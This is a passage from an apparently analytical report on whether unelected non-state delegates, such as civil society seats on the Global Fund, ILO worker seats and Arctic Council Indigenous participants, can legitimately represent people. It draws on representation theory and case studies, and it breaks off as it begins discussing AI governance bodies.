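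KFF made this comparison while the World Bank was designing what became the Pandemic Fund, which funds preparation for future outbreaks. Advocates complained that the Bank's first plan would give civil society only observer status. The Bank noted in its paper the opposing concern that a more inclusive board might be slower and more complicated. Both concerns were reasonable, since adding members who can object usually slows agreement, but leaving them out means the board will hear about some problems too late.

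### Why the comparison can't isolate the effect of a seat

The effect of a seat can be hard to separate from the strength of the movement that won it. KFF found that bodies concerned with HIV and tuberculosis, and those founded after 2000, were more likely to include civil society than older UN agencies. People with HIV had demanded a part in decisions since the early years of the epidemic, and 42 governments endorsed their greater involvement in 1994. Activists strong enough to win seats could probably have influenced policy without them. If the Global Fund listens to patients more than the World Health Organization does, the difference may come from the movement that helped create the Fund rather than from civil society's three votes on its board.

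Bias can also make a seat look less influential than it is. A government may drop a proposal because it expects the communities' member to oppose it, and nobody records that the seat changed the decision. Studies that rely on votes would miss such cases, while studies that rely on delegates' memories would probably exaggerate the seat's influence.

Comparing one institution before and after a group gained a vote would avoid some of these problems. But the Global Fund was only two years old, and still changing in many other ways, when it gave communities a vote. KFF cites studies that credit civil society's involvement with spreading home treatment for malaria and community delivery of HIV medicines, but even these are mostly about involvement in general. They make a reasonable case for listening to patients, but they can't show how much worse the decisions would have been if patients could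 speak but not vote.

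## What entitles someone to speak for people who did not choose them?

A delegate may change a board's decisions and still have no good claim to speak for the people she says she represents. Ana, a hypothetical Brazilian woman with HIV, holds the patients' seat on the board of an international health fund. A committee of fellow patients chose her from a group of applicants, much as the Global Fund's communities delegation chooses its members. The board is deciding whether to stop paying for village clinics in Malawi and expand a city hospital instead. Ana wants to keep the clinics and tells the board that patients need their medicine close to home. The Malawian patients have never heard of her, and some would prefer the long bus ride to the city, where no neighbour can see them collecting HIV drugs.

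### Authorisation and accountability

Modern discussions usually start from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that Pitkin distinguished four views of representation. On the descriptive view, a representative resembles the people she represents. On the symbolic view, she stands for them, as a flag stands for a country. On the substantive view, she acts in their interest. The formalistic view concerns the arrangements for authorisation, by which people give someone the right to act for them, and accountability, by which they can make her answer for what she did. An election provides both, because voters choose their member of parliament and can later vote her out.

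Ana fits the descriptive view fairly well, since she has the same illness as the Malawian patients. She fails the formal test, because they did not appoint her and can't dismiss her. She also has trouble meeting Pitkin's own definition of representing, "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Ana may be acting in the patients' interest, but she can't be responsive to them because they have never told her anything.

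Most NGOs fail the formal test for the same reason. Montanaro's *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* gives Oxfam, Amnesty International and the musician Bono as examples. Bono once said that he represented many Africans with no voice, and added, "They haven't asked me to represent them." The writer Michael Edwards pointed out that if the NGOs that protested against trade talks in Seattle were wrong about trade, the harm would fall on farmers who had never heard of Christian Aid or Save the Children. Unions similarly object that NGOs have no register of the people they speak for.

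NGOs often reply that they don't represent anyone. *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (Rubenstein 2014) cites a survey in which fewer than 10% of international NGOs claimed to speak for the global South or its NGOs. Rubenstein also searched the websites of 15 of the largest humanitarian and development organisations in 2012 and found none that claimed to represent poor people. They prefer to call themselves partners. Ana can't use this defence, because her seat exists to represent patients.

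To apply the formal test, one only has to ask who appointed Ana and who can remove her. But nobody holds worldwide elections among patients, so no patients' delegate on an international board could pass. Ana would fail just as a film star who had read one article about HIV would. Montanaro notes that, on the standard accounts, what such people do is undemocratic whatever good comes of it. Several theorists have therefore looked for a test that a delegate could pass without an election.

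### Claims that people can reject

In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) argued that Pitkin had treated the represented as a known group whose interests a representative could easily identify. In his view, anyone who speaks for a group also has to describe it, and every description leaves something out. He therefore treats representation, even by elected officials, as a claim that somebody makes and others may dispute.

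Saward divides a claim to represent others into a maker, a subject, an object, a referent and an audience. Ana is the maker when she addresses the board, and also the subject, because she puts herself forward as the patients' representative. The referent is the actual patients in Malawi, with all their different wishes. The object is Ana's picture of them as people who want a clinic nearby, and the board is her audience. Patients who care more about privacy than distance are part of the referent, but Ana's picture leaves them out.

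An audience can reject a claim. Saward gives the example of Michael Howard, who led Britain's Conservatives into the 2005 election and portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, which the vote did not really support. People can also dispute a claim about themselves, which Saward calls "reading back". He acknowledges that this may not happen, because a claim can silence the people it describes and elites have better access to the means of making claims. Still, if Ana has described a patient to the board, the patient at least has a description to object to.

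Saward's article explains how representation works and sets aside the question of when it is legitimate. The distinction matters because the audience that accepts a claim to represent people may not be the people themselves. If western politicians accept that Bono symbolises the needs of indebted countries, he will probably get a meeting with them, even though nobody in those countries has agreed to let him represent them. In *Making Representations*, Saward summarises the answer he gave in a 2010 book, which is that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy from "acceptance by an appropriate constituency under certain conditions".

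For Ana, the appropriate constituency surely includes the patients who use the clinics. They can't accept a claim they have never heard, so the absence of complaints from Malawi doesn't show that they accept it. She would have to get her claim to them, perhaps through clinic staff or local radio, and give them a safe way to object. If a survey then found that 800 of 1,000 patients endorsed her claim, she would have decent evidence that she speaks for them about the clinics, though not about whatever the board discusses next. Somebody would still have to decide what share was enough and what Ana owed the other 200.

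Saward thinks that claims help to create the groups they describe. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* traces this idea back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who held that the people exist as a people only because a sovereign represents them. A commentary on Saward's book, also called *Making representations*, discusses the worry this raises about judging claims against the groups they describe. If Ana's speech partly creates "Malawian patients" as a group with a common wish, it is unclear what one could compare the speech with.

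Saward accepts that there are always real people behind a claim, but he thinks a strict standard of truth is too demanding for politics. Part of Ana's claim can be true or false in the ordinary way. Researchers can measure how far patients live from a clinic and how many stop treatment after one closes. But there may be no settled fact about what the patients want as a group, especially if nobody has asked them to discuss it together.

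### Communication, results and control

Montanaro is more willing than Saward was in his 2006 article to say when a self-appointed representative is democratic. She argues that such representatives can represent others democratically but don't always. In *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination*, she holds that their claims let people define themselves by accepting or rejecting what others say on their behalf.

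Living in a community or sharing its members' race or gender may make it easier for a representative to communicate with them and answer to them, and many people assume it makes her well placed to speak for them. But Montanaro argues that members may care less about shared traits than about whether the representative talks to them and gets results that benefit them.

If she is right, Ana's diagnosis matters less than it first seems. Having HIV has taught Ana about side effects and stigma, which a health minister may know only from reports, but not about bus fares in Malawi. To represent the patients, she would need to ask them what they want, tell them how she voted, and deal with their replies, all of which she could document. Her results are harder to check, because the clinics might have stayed open without her. A competent official could also save the clinics without speaking to any patients,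 so good results alone don't make anyone a representative.

In *Global Stakeholder Democracy*, Macdonald (2008) argues that actors other than states can legitimately represent people in global politics. She uses "public power" to mean, roughly, power that affects other people's lives seriously enough that they deserve some control over it. Both states and NGOs can have such power. The people subject to it form a "stakeholder community", which may cross borders. Macdonald wants representatives of stakeholders to deliberate with one another. These representatives need not be elected, as long as stakeholders have other ways to authorise them and hold them to account.

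Macdonald and Macdonald make a similar argument about accountability in an article on labour standards in the global garment industry. They say that institutions other than elections could provide democratic accountability in global politics, which many people think is out of reach because worldwide elections are impractical.

The fund has power over the Malawian patients, so on Macdonald's view they should have some control over the person who speaks for them. The fund could let patients' associations in the affected countries send Ana instructions before a vote, demand her reasons afterwards, and remove her if enough of them agreed. An outsider could easily check whether such rules existed and whether anyone had used them. If no association had ever tried to remove Ana, it would be harder to tell whether the patients were content with her or didn't know about the rule.

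The people who run the associations also need someone to authorise them. If 3,000 paying members elected the head of Malawi's association, she has a good claim to speak for those members, but a much weaker claim to speak for a patient who hides his diagnosis and joins no association. That patient is also the most likely to prefer the city hospital, so a system built on associations could miss the same people Ana's speech left out.

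How much control to demand may depend on what a representative does. Political Science Now's *Systemic Representation* summarises a framework that sets different standards for unelected representatives according to their place in the whole democratic system. This seems sensible, since an activist who hands out leaflets outside the meeting needs less authority than Ana, whose vote might help to close a clinic. It is hard to see how acceptance or good communication could replace some power to remove someone who holds a voting seat.

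### Representing ways of seeing a problem

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, suggest that Ana may not need to represent the patients. They think Bono's claim makes more sense if he represents a discourse, meaning a shared way of understanding a subject, including who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another. In Bono's discourse, Africans are victims of an unjust world who can do little for themselves and have a claim on the conscience of the rich. This discourse may have few followers in Africa.

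One argument for representing discourses is that decisions improve when people criticise them from every relevant angle, no matter how many people hold each view. Dryzek and Niemeyer even see some use for a view that nobody holds, and mention the Catholic Church's former practice of appointing a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints. They also cite research showing that discussion tends to make a group that already leans one way more extreme, which is a reason to include strong opponents from the start.

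Another argument is that one person may hold several conflicting views. A government employee might prefer one party on moral grounds but vote for its rival because he fears losing his job. His vote then reflects only the fear. A forum with a speaker for each discourse could hear both his moral view and his fear. Similarly, a Malawian patient may want a clinic nearby but dread being seen there.

Dryzek and Niemeyer describe several ways to find the right people, of which Q methodology is the most systematic. Researchers collect 35 to 60 statements about an issue and ask each participant to sort them from "most agree" to "most disagree". They then use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to group similar sorts into a small number of discourses and calculate how closely each participant matches each one. A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses, one of which was a continued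 commitment to democracy despite the country's political disasters. The participant who matched it best, a public relations manager, scored 70, where 100 would be perfect agreement.

Researchers could do the same with several hundred patients in Malawi, using statements such as "I would rather travel all day than let my neighbours find out." Suppose they found one discourse about care close to home and another about privacy. If Ana sorted the same statements and scored 70 on the first and 10 on the second, she could reasonably speak for the first, even though she is Brazilian and no patient has heard of her. The board would need someone else to speak for the second. This check is more precise than any the other theories offer.

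Here, the people who match a discourse most closely could authorise a representative by choosing her from among themselves. To remain accountable, she must justify any change of mind in terms that make sense within the discourse. If Ana came to support the hospital, she would have to explain how it helped patients who need care nearby, not just how it improved efficiency. She might argue, for instance, that the savings would pay for a mobile clinic.

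The method gives a good deal of power to whoever chooses the statements and interprets the results. Dryzek and Niemeyer recognise the danger of handing authority to unaccountable social scientists. They recommend using ordinary people's own words, combining several methods, and asking participants whether the description of their discourse fits them. They would also let citizens take part in the research.

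A larger problem arises when the representatives vote. If nine in ten patients want care close to home and one in ten wants privacy above all, each discourse might still get one seat. That is fair in a discussion, where a good argument needs to be made only once, but in a vote it gives the minority as much weight as the majority. Dryzek and Niemeyer don't claim to offer a complete theory of democracy, and such a chamber could advise other bodies instead of deciding. They see no justification for letting its members veto decisions that affect their discourse. Their theory therefore supports giving Ana a hearing more clearly than giving her a vote, let alone a share in a power to block proposals.

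### Judging NGOs by their use of power

Rubenstein thinks it is a mistake to focus on representation, at least when judging international NGOs, because people can't agree on when representation is happening. If it happens only when an NGO says so, the NGO can escape criticism by denying it. If it happens whenever an audience thinks so, the NGO has no say in which standard applies to it. If it happens whenever someone describes a group's interests to a third party, the same report may count both as representation and as ordinary participation in public debate.

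International NGOs also do much besides representing people, such as putting local groups in touch with officials. Even when they represent people, they are often second-best, because they know less than local groups and don't answer to the people affected. An NGO that tried to represent people as well as possible might therefore do the wrong thing, since it may be more democratic to step back and help someone else speak.

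Rubenstein proposes judging NGOs by how they use their power to shape what governments and other coercive institutions do. Her main example is a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, that required companies to show that their minerals did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or had not contributed to the conflict there. Two NGOs, ENOUGH and Global Witness, helped write the provision and influenced who spoke about it at an official hearing. Critics warned that mining companies would leave and put tens of thousands of miners out of work. Congolese civil society groups later estimated that the law had seriously harmed between 5 and 12 million miners and dependants. ENOUGH disputes the critics' account.

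Rubenstein identifies four misuses of power. An NGO may seriously harm poor people's basic interests, or push aside people with a better claim to speak. It may keep the ability to interfere in others' lives without having to consider what they want. It may also make a "lowball" offer, which a poorer partner accepts only because injustice has left it with no better option. Even if the two NGOs were right about the minerals, they would still have pushed aside the Congolese groups that wanted to contest their account.

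Oxfam did better in Ghana, in her view. Oxfam and three Ghanaian NGOs argued in a 2011 report that national health insurance might cover as little as 18% of the population, when official figures implied 62%. Ghanaians debated the report fiercely, and the insurance authority eventually changed how it counted. Nobody had elected Oxfam, but Ghana's democracy limited what the charity could do. Still, the World Bank kept referring to "the Oxfam report", which may have reduced the Ghanaian NGOs' role in the debate.

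Under this approach, Ana doesn't need the Malawian patients' permission to speak, but she must avoid helping to close a service some of them depend on, and she must make room for Malawians who could speak better than she can. Records of who drafted the proposal and who addressed the board would show whether she made room. Harm to basic interests is harder to judge in advance, even with careful research. Global Witness had published surveys of mining communities and may still have got the answer wrong.

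Rubenstein wrote about international NGOs, mostly from rich countries, and only suspects that her arguments extend to others. Her arguments fit a reserved seat imperfectly. If the fund has one seat for patients, Ana keeps every other patient out by holding it. Resigning wouldn't solve this, because the next delegate would do the same, but she can invite a Malawian patient to address the board or help her draft a proposal. The fund also has to decide who should get the seat. Rubenstein's advice to avoid displacing "more legitimate" representatives helps only if one can tell who they are, which brings back the question she hoped to set aside.

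### Do funders choose which claims people hear?

All these theories face the objection that who gets to make a claim depends on money. Suppose a foundation that favours village clinics pays for Ana's travel and staff, and turns down a group that campaigns for patients' privacy. A survey then finds that most Malawian patients accept what Ana says about them. They may well mean it, but they have never heard the other group's case, so their acceptance shows only that they prefer Ana's claim to having no one speak for them.

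The objection can apply even if everyone is honest. Ana may have believed in village clinics for twenty years before the foundation found her. Rubenstein reports a similar concern from the political scientist Séverine Autesserre, who says that ENOUGH and Global Witness had economic and institutional reasons to accept that minerals were driving the Congolese war. Local NGOs often depend on international ones for funds, and Rubenstein doubts that the two can be fully equal while that is so, even if their staff treat each other politely.

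Saward could reply that the patients remain free to reject a claim, whoever paid for it. That freedom doesn't help much if they hear only one claim, or hear it after the board has voted. Elected politicians also need donors, but voters usually get to compare at least two candidates and can remove the winner.

Dryzek and Niemeyer have a better reply, because their method starts from what patients think and not from which groups are already organised. Detailed interviews could uncover the wish for privacy even if no organisation had campaigned for it. But someone must also pay for the interviews, and a funder could influence which questions the researchers ask. Publishing the statements and letting patients check the results would make this influence easier to spot.

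Rubenstein asks NGOs to be wary of exploiting their partners' weakness, though she doesn't ask them to refuse unequal partnerships, since a poor organisation may be better off with a flawed offer than with none. She suggests that a fairer offer to the Ghanaian NGOs would have given them influence in proportion to their expertise or the size of the group they represented, regardless of what they could pay. Ana's foundation could follow the same principle by funding the privacy campaigners as well and giving up any say in who gets the seat.

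Local groups sometimes have information that funders need. Rubenstein cites research on NGOs in India that could influence international activists by threatening to stop giving them information, though she adds that such cases are rare. Malawian patients know before anyone in Geneva when a clinic has run out of drugs. If Ana relies on them for that news, they have some influence over her even though they did not choose her.

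## Can non-state seats represent people left out by their government or by membership rules?

Ana, the Brazilian patients' delegate, had never met the Malawians she spoke for, but the Global Fund also has seats much closer to patients. A country that applies for its money normally needs a Country Coordinating Mechanism (CCM), a national committee on which NGOs and people affected by the diseases sit beside officials. A committee like this might help people unrepresented at home, such as the gay man with HIV whose government treats him as a criminal. It can't help someone like the doctor in Taipei, because an institution won't set up a committee in a state that hasn't joined it. People outside the membership need seats that don't depend on their state, and those are rare.

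### The rules for national committees

A CCM drafts the country's funding request, nominates the principal recipients (the ministries or NGOs that receive a grant and pass some of it on), and oversees how they use the money. CCM Ghana's *CCM Eligibility Requirements* lists the Global Fund's six conditions for these committees. The three that concern who takes part require a committee to include people living with the diseases and people from other affected groups, have a process for electing its non-government members, and manage conflicts of interest. The Global Fund also requires applicants to document their efforts to involve key populations, such as sex workers and people who use drugs, in drafting the request.

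The Fund is less strict about the number of seats. It recommends that civil society hold 40% of them, according to Lambin and colleagues, but following its recommendations is not a condition of funding, according to guidelines quoted by Aidspan. On a committee of 30 that decides by simple majority, 40% would be 12 members, who would need four more votes to pass anything. A government with 16 seats could outvote them.

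People who feel excluded can complain to the Fund, whose guidance recommends a closer look at committees with reported problems. In exceptional cases, applicants can also bypass the committee. The Global Fund's *Country Coordinating Mechanism Policy* (2018) allows this in countries at war or without a legitimate government, and the Fund has long made the same exception for countries that suppress civil society. In 2003 five Russian NGOs used this route to apply jointly for HIV money, and they got it. Bypassing the committee is probably the strongest protection the system offers people unrepresented at home, because their government can't veto the application. But a grant pays for services and doesn't give them a say in the laws that criminalize them.

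None of the six conditions protects a committee member from arrest. A sex worker who stands for election to a CCM has to disclose her work to officials, and probably to her rivals. A salaried employee of an AIDS charity could take the seat at much less risk, but might know little about avoiding the police. A Fund official told Lambin and colleagues that it was still difficult to involve affected communities, partly because their countries marginalise and criminalise them.

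### India's committee

The most detailed account of a CCM comes from India. Kapilashrami and McPake (2013), in *Transforming governance or reinforcing hierarchies and competition*, used ethnographic fieldwork and 70 interviews to argue that the Fund's money drew together groups with conflicting aims, which then competed for control. *Understanding public private partnerships* (Kapilashrami, 2010), the doctoral thesis behind the article, describes how the committee chose its members.

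India set up its CCM early in 2002 to meet the Fund's first deadline. One person involved said the health ministry put together 16 names, "mainly friends of friends". Only two NGOs had places, and both ran programmes with some government assistance. Pressure from the Fund and from new networks of people with HIV brought some improvement. In 2004 the president of one network became vice-chair, and an NGO became a principal recipient alongside the government's AIDS agency.

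In 2006 the Fund issued new guidelines, and India began to let NGOs elect their own members online. The election filled four of civil society's eight seats, and a second attempt in 2007 didn't fill the rest. Organisations had to meet requirements for structure and scale, measured mainly by turnover, which shut out small local groups. Online voting also made it hard for groups in remote districts to take part. One elected member logged in to find that someone had already voted on their organisation's behalf.

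A senior official who worked on the Fund's Indian grants told Kapilashrami that government bodies held 18 of the 34 seats, so the government could win any vote even if every other member opposed it. State institutions also supplied the academic members, and most of the NGOs received government money. The official also described getting a proposal at one o'clock for a meeting at three to approve it. Even if all eight elected NGO seats had been filled, those members could not have done much in two hours.

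This is good evidence that a government can follow the Fund's rules on representation and still keep control. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because it comes from one country and some interviewees had competed unsuccessfully for grants. It also doesn't show what Indian NGOs would have achieved without the committee. Many of them told Kapilashrami that working with the government gave them a chance to influence national policy. More recently, APCASO's *Are their voices heard* described Indian civil society as well organised and active on the CCM, but still facing officials reluctant to share decisions.

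A seat may also become more useful with time. In *Role of the Global Fund in national HIV/AIDS response in Myanmar*, a qualitative study from 2021, a member of a local NGO recalls being afraid to speak in front of the minister who chaired the national committee. Later, the NGO's representatives spoke when they needed to and came to see their participation as meaningful. This is one interview, and it can't show whether the minister paid attention to what they said.

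### Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Shelley, Kamya and colleagues (2020), in *Partnership and Participation*, studied who worked with whom on two countries' applications to the Fund in 2017. They asked people who had taken part to name up to ten collaborators each, and drew a network from the answers. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 40 of the 67 people they approached replied, and the network had 152 people. In Uganda, 30 of 65 replied, and the network had 118.

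NGOs and civil society made up 47% of the Congolese network and 22% of the Ugandan one. About two thirds of their links in each country were to other kinds of organisation. Most respondents said partnership had made the process more inclusive and its decisions fairer, but nearly a third in each country also said it had created competition and conflict.

Members of the network did not necessarily have influence. Government, CCM and technical partners were more central overall, and Ugandan civil society groups tended to cluster at the edges, perhaps because they worked through one umbrella organisation. Some Congolese civil society members said in interviews that nobody took their participation seriously and that it served only to satisfy the Fund. Only a quarter of the people in the Congolese network were women, and 42% of those women belonged to small groups with no link to the main network.

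The survey may make civil society look better connected than it was. Shelley and colleagues treated every link as mutual, so an activist who named an official was counted as his collaborator even if he would not have named her. Many people didn't reply, and anyone the process had excluded completely would probably not appear. The study also did not record which proposals civil society made or which of them reached the final application, so a gay man in Kampala could have had a representative in the network without any of his requests being included.

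### The cuts of 2025

Representation on these committees became more important in 2025, when the United States withdrew much of its foreign aid and the Global Fund reduced its own grants. In February 2026 four global networks of key populations published an account of what followed, INPUD's *The Canary in the Coal Mine?* (2026). (INPUD is the International Network of People who Use Drugs. The other three networks represent sex workers, transgender people, and gay and bisexual men.)

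In April 2025 the Fund told CCMs and grant recipients to pause activities it did not consider critical to life-saving services. According to INPUD, it did so without consulting communities, and the activities affected included harm reduction, advocacy and the monitoring of services by patients. Countries learned at the end of July how much they would lose, and had until early November to revise more than 200 grants. Key population groups received detailed requests at the last minute. Human rights programmes and those led by key populations were often among the first to lose money.

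Countries still restored many of the paused activities, some expanded harm reduction, and a few paid for more community-run drop-in centres. INPUD credits this to campaigning by local groups, with help from the global networks. A webinar drew nearly 200 people, and 60 survey responses from 31 countries helped groups decide which services to defend. But representatives said they had to fight harder than ever to get into the meetings, and young people, migrants and refugees were often missing.

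The Fund's guidance suggested moving HIV prevention for key populations into ordinary health services where staff were competent and protections against discrimination existed. It did not make clear who would decide whether a clinic met this standard. That decision could matter more to the gay man with HIV than the size of the budget. If officials judge the local state clinic safe and close the drop-in centre, he may stop seeking care because he fears the clinic will report him.

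INPUD's report comes from organisations that want more money and influence for the groups they represent, and they checked its findings with their own communities. It covers only HIV grants and leaves out some regions. Still, the organisations had no obvious reason to exaggerate the successes, because these weakened their case for reform. They could not yet say how many of the groups' budgets were kept in the final grants, because the groups hadn't seen those grants.

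Civil society groups may also have less access after a country has written its application. During the next stage, the Global Fund's *Design Funding Requests and Sign Quality Grants* requires larger CCMs to hold at least two meetings where members, including civil society, can comment. But INPUD found that key population organisations were rarely present when others later revised the grants. A government could therefore agree in the application to pay for a drop-in centre, then remove it a year later, probably with no one from the centre present.

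### Watchdogs that receive grants

An NGO on a CCM may oversee a grant and also depend on it for funding. Suppose the NGO runs three clinics with money from the health ministry's grant and discovers that the ministry let HIV drugs expire in a warehouse. If the NGO reports this, the ministry can choose another partner next year, and the clinics may close. If it says nothing, the patients who rely on it to monitor the grant will not learn why the drugs ran out.

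Something like this seems to have happened in Peru. Lambin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Amaya and colleagues, who interviewed 35 people involved in HIV work in Lima in late 2011. According to Lambin and colleagues, the study found that civil society groups were less able to hold the government to its agreements once they became responsible for running programmes. The study covered only one city, so the finding may not hold for groups elsewhere.

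The usual remedy is for a member to leave the room when the committee discusses that member's own application. In India, however, a non-government principal recipient told Kapilashrami that the CCM had asked the recipient's representatives to leave, while the government's AIDS agency stayed, although it was bidding too. When the rule is applied this way, the ministry stays in the discussion without the NGO that might object to it.

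A ban on grants to civil society members would create a different problem. *Post‐global fund HIV financing*, by Jommaroeng, Somphoh and colleagues, who work for Thai HIV and community groups, reported that the Global Fund paid for 95% of the HIV programmes run by civil society in Thailand. Under a ban, many such groups would have to choose between a seat and their services, and those that kept the seat might soon know much less about patients. INPUD proposes a separate fund that would pay groups led by key populations directly. These groups would depend less on their health ministry but more on the Global Fund, and the networks proposing the separate fund would influence how it worked.

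### NGOs that governments control

A government may also create organisations that claim to be independent of it, known as GONGOs (government-organised non-governmental organisations). A GONGO has its own name, office and legal status, but officials choose its leaders or can close it if it opposes them. The German Labour Front and the Soviet unions played a similar role at the ILO.

Elections don't necessarily keep GONGOs out. One elected member of India's CCM recalled that 122 organisations were entitled to vote for the eight NGO representatives. If each organisation could vote for eight candidates, a ministry that controlled 62 of the organisations could fill every seat and still claim the election was free. There is no evidence that India's government tried this, but preventing it would require checking the voters as well as the candidates.

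A government-organised NGO (GONGO) is hard to distinguish from a poor organisation that needs public money. One of India's principal recipients was an NGO whose director had been a senior official. Its partners chose it largely for its good relations with the government. Those relations might help it win money for them or make it reluctant to complain. It would help to know who can dismiss such an organisation's leaders and whether it has ever opposed the government on something important.

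In 2010 and 2011 the Fund held back payments to China, partly because it thought too little of an AIDS grant was reaching community groups. The government had its own idea of which organisations counted as community groups. *Development assistance, donor–recipient dynamic, and domestic policy*, a 2024 case study, credits the Fund with helping to establish a role for civil society groups in a state-dominated system. A donor can insist on independent groups while a country needs its grant, but it has less leverage over a country like China, which could pay for its own AIDS programme.

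An opinion piece published by Aidspan argues that civil society remains marginal in many countries where an authoritarian government sees NGOs as a threat. Such a government has good reason to set up government-organized NGOs (GONGOs), since the Global Fund requires it to seat someone from civil society.

### Workers outside the ILO's membership

The ILO's seats do little for workers in countries that don't belong to it. North Korea is not a member, so its workers have no delegate at the Conference and no part in electing the Governing Body's worker members.

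South Africa gave notice in 1964 that it would leave the ILO, after African delegates had protested against its presence. Black South Africans lost a worker delegate, but one who had mostly spoken for white workers. The government had always chosen the country's worker delegates, and its labour law left most black workers out of the official system of unions and bargaining.

The ILO found other ways to involve them. The Conference condemned apartheid in 1964, and the organisation reported on South African labour conditions every year. From the 1970s it invited liberation movements recognised by the Organisation of African Unity, including the African National Congress, to speak but not vote. In 1988 the Congress of South African Trade Unions complained to the ILO about a new labour law. Because South Africa still belonged to the United Nations, the complaint could go forward through the UN,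 but only if the South African government consented. The government consented in 1991, when apartheid was already collapsing. ILO investigators visited the next year and recommended changes to the law. South Africa rejoined the ILO in 1994.

South Africans outside the membership therefore got a hearing, and eventually an investigation, without having a vote. They also had advantages that few others would have. Most governments opposed apartheid, strong unions inside the country supplied evidence, and African states were willing to speak for the liberation movements. It is hard to say how much the ILO's work contributed to the end of apartheid, because sanctions, strikes and unrest were also putting pressure on the government.

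Taiwan's workers have a weaker version of this. The ILO recognised Beijing as China's representative in 1971, and Taiwan has had no delegates since. But the Chinese Federation of Labour, a Taiwanese union federation, belongs to the International Trade Union Confederation, which in practice chooses the worker members of the ILO's Governing Body. If the doctor in Taipei belonged to one of the federation's unions, she could ask her union to pass a problem through the federation to the confederation, which could ask a worker member to raise it at the ILO. Each of these three organisations has its own priorities, and her request would compete with requests from hundreds of other affiliates.

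Her union could not use the complaint procedure that South African unions used, because Taiwan does not belong to the UN. A confederation also has to work with member governments and may hesitate to offend Beijing over Taiwan. North Korean workers are worse off, because they have no independent union that could join a confederation. International unions therefore help people outside the membership only where workers can organise freely at home.

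### Countries that lose their grants

A country can also lose eligibility for Global Fund grants while its people still need help. The Fund decides eligibility mainly by income and disease burden, so economic growth can end a grant even if the government still refuses to treat some of its citizens. In July 2026 the Developing Country NGO Delegation reported that 61 of the Fund's national disease programmes, in 35 countries, would receive their last grants in the next round. Another 21 programmes in 12 countries are expected to end in the following round. The delegation warned that services for key populations would remain essential in countries that criminalise these groups.

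Civil society might then lose its national seats as well as the money. *The integration of the global HIV/AIDS response into universal health coverage* (2019) suggests that few countries would have set up a CCM if the Fund had not required one. People interviewed in Indonesia, where the national AIDS commission had already closed, doubted that the CCM would survive the end of funding. Brazil gives some reason for hope. The Fund refused it further tuberculosis money in 2009, but activists and officials interviewed in 2012 for *The effects of Global Fund financing on health governance in Brazil* thought that the government and civil society were still committed to working together. However, both had been working on tuberculosis before the Fund arrived, so Brazil's experience might not apply to Indonesia.

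The effect on the Fund's own board is less clear. *Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance* (2013) describes the developing-country NGOs' seat as one for NGOs based in countries that receive grants. On a strict reading, a Peruvian NGO would leave the constituency when Peru's last grant ended. The delegation might let such NGOs stay in practice, but its July report discusses support for local groups after the grants end without mentioning their place in the delegation. The communities delegation asks applicants about their experience of the diseases, so a Peruvian with HIV would still seem to qualify.

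That makes the communities' seat unusual among the arrangements here, because it could represent someone whose country has no current relationship with the institution. It would still be a poor substitute for a national committee for the gay man with HIV. If his government closes the drop-in centre after the Fund leaves, the communities' member can complain to the board, but the board will no longer have a grant to threaten to withhold.

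### Indigenous peoples on the Arctic Council

The Arctic Council gives seats to peoples whose homelands cross state borders. Eight states founded it in 1996: Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Six Indigenous organisations sit with them as Permanent Participants. An organisation qualifies if it represents one Indigenous people living in more than one Arctic state, or several Indigenous peoples living in a single Arctic state. The Saami Council, for example, has members from Finland, Norway, Sweden and Russia.

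Permanent Participants have no vote. The eight states decide by consensus, but the council's founding declaration provides for full consultation with the Indigenous organisations. This gives them a much stronger position than ordinary observers, though a single state can still block a decision that all six organisations want. The declaration also requires that there be fewer Permanent Participants than member states, so there can be at most seven unless another state joins.

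A seat of this kind can help people unrepresented at home. If Norway ignores Saami reindeer herders, the Saami Council can raise their case with seven other governments, and Norway can't remove council members who come from Finland or Sweden. An organisation based in one country is easier for that country's government to control. In November 2012 Russia's justice ministry suspended RAIPON, the Permanent Participant for Russia's Indigenous peoples. It reopened the following year under a new president, a member of parliament from the ruling party. In 2022 it publicly supported the invasion of Ukraine. RAIPON kept its seat, but Indigenous Russians who opposed the war could hardly rely on it to speak for them.

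The Arctic arrangement provides only limited evidence about whether non-state seats can represent people outside the membership. The peoples it represents live in several states, all of them members of the council. The council has never had to decide whether to seat a people whose government refused to join or whom the other states did not want. An Inuit organisation can represent people in both Alaska and Canada because the United States and Canada accepted it when they founded the council. China's government would be unlikely to accept a Taiwanese organisation on the same terms.

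The table sets each arrangement against the two groups.

| Arrangement | People unrepresented at home | People outside the membership | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on the Global Fund's national committees | Gave them access and helped to protect some services in 2025, though governments often kept control | No help, since each committee belongs to a country seeking grants | Which of their proposals reached the final grants, and what would have happened without seats |
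| Global Fund applications that bypass a committee | Paid for services without the government's approval, as in Russia | No help unless the Fund makes their country eligible | Whether the grants led to any change in national policy |
| The communities' seat on the Global Fund's board | Gave them a vote that needs no government's approval | Seems open to people whose country has lost its grants | Whether people from such countries take part and affect decisions |
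| Worker seats at the ILO | Gave them a delegate only where the government nominated an independent one | No delegates of their own | How often worker members take up cases from non-member countries |
| Liberation movements and union complaints at the ILO | Gave black South Africans a hearing that their own government had denied them | Worked after South Africa left, but the investigation needed its government's consent | How much the ILO added to sanctions and domestic pressure |
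| International union confederations | Can carry complaints past a hostile government | Gave Taiwanese unions an indirect route to the ILO | Any decision that changed because of a Taiwanese affiliate |
| Permanent Participants on the Arctic Council | Gave Indigenous peoples consultation rights but no vote | Untested, because the peoples concerned live in member states | How often states changed a decision after consulting them |

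## What say do non-state groups have in AI governance today?

The Indigenous organisations on the Arctic Council can't vote, but the member states have promised to consult them fully. International bodies that deal with AI usually give non-state groups less say than that. Companies, NGOs and researchers can comment, and governments then negotiate the text among themselves. The ILO is an exception, because employers and workers help write what it adopts on AI. These examples show how much say governments have been willing to share, but they don't show how the board of an AI advisor would work, because none of these bodies owns or runs an AI system.

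### The UN's scientific panel

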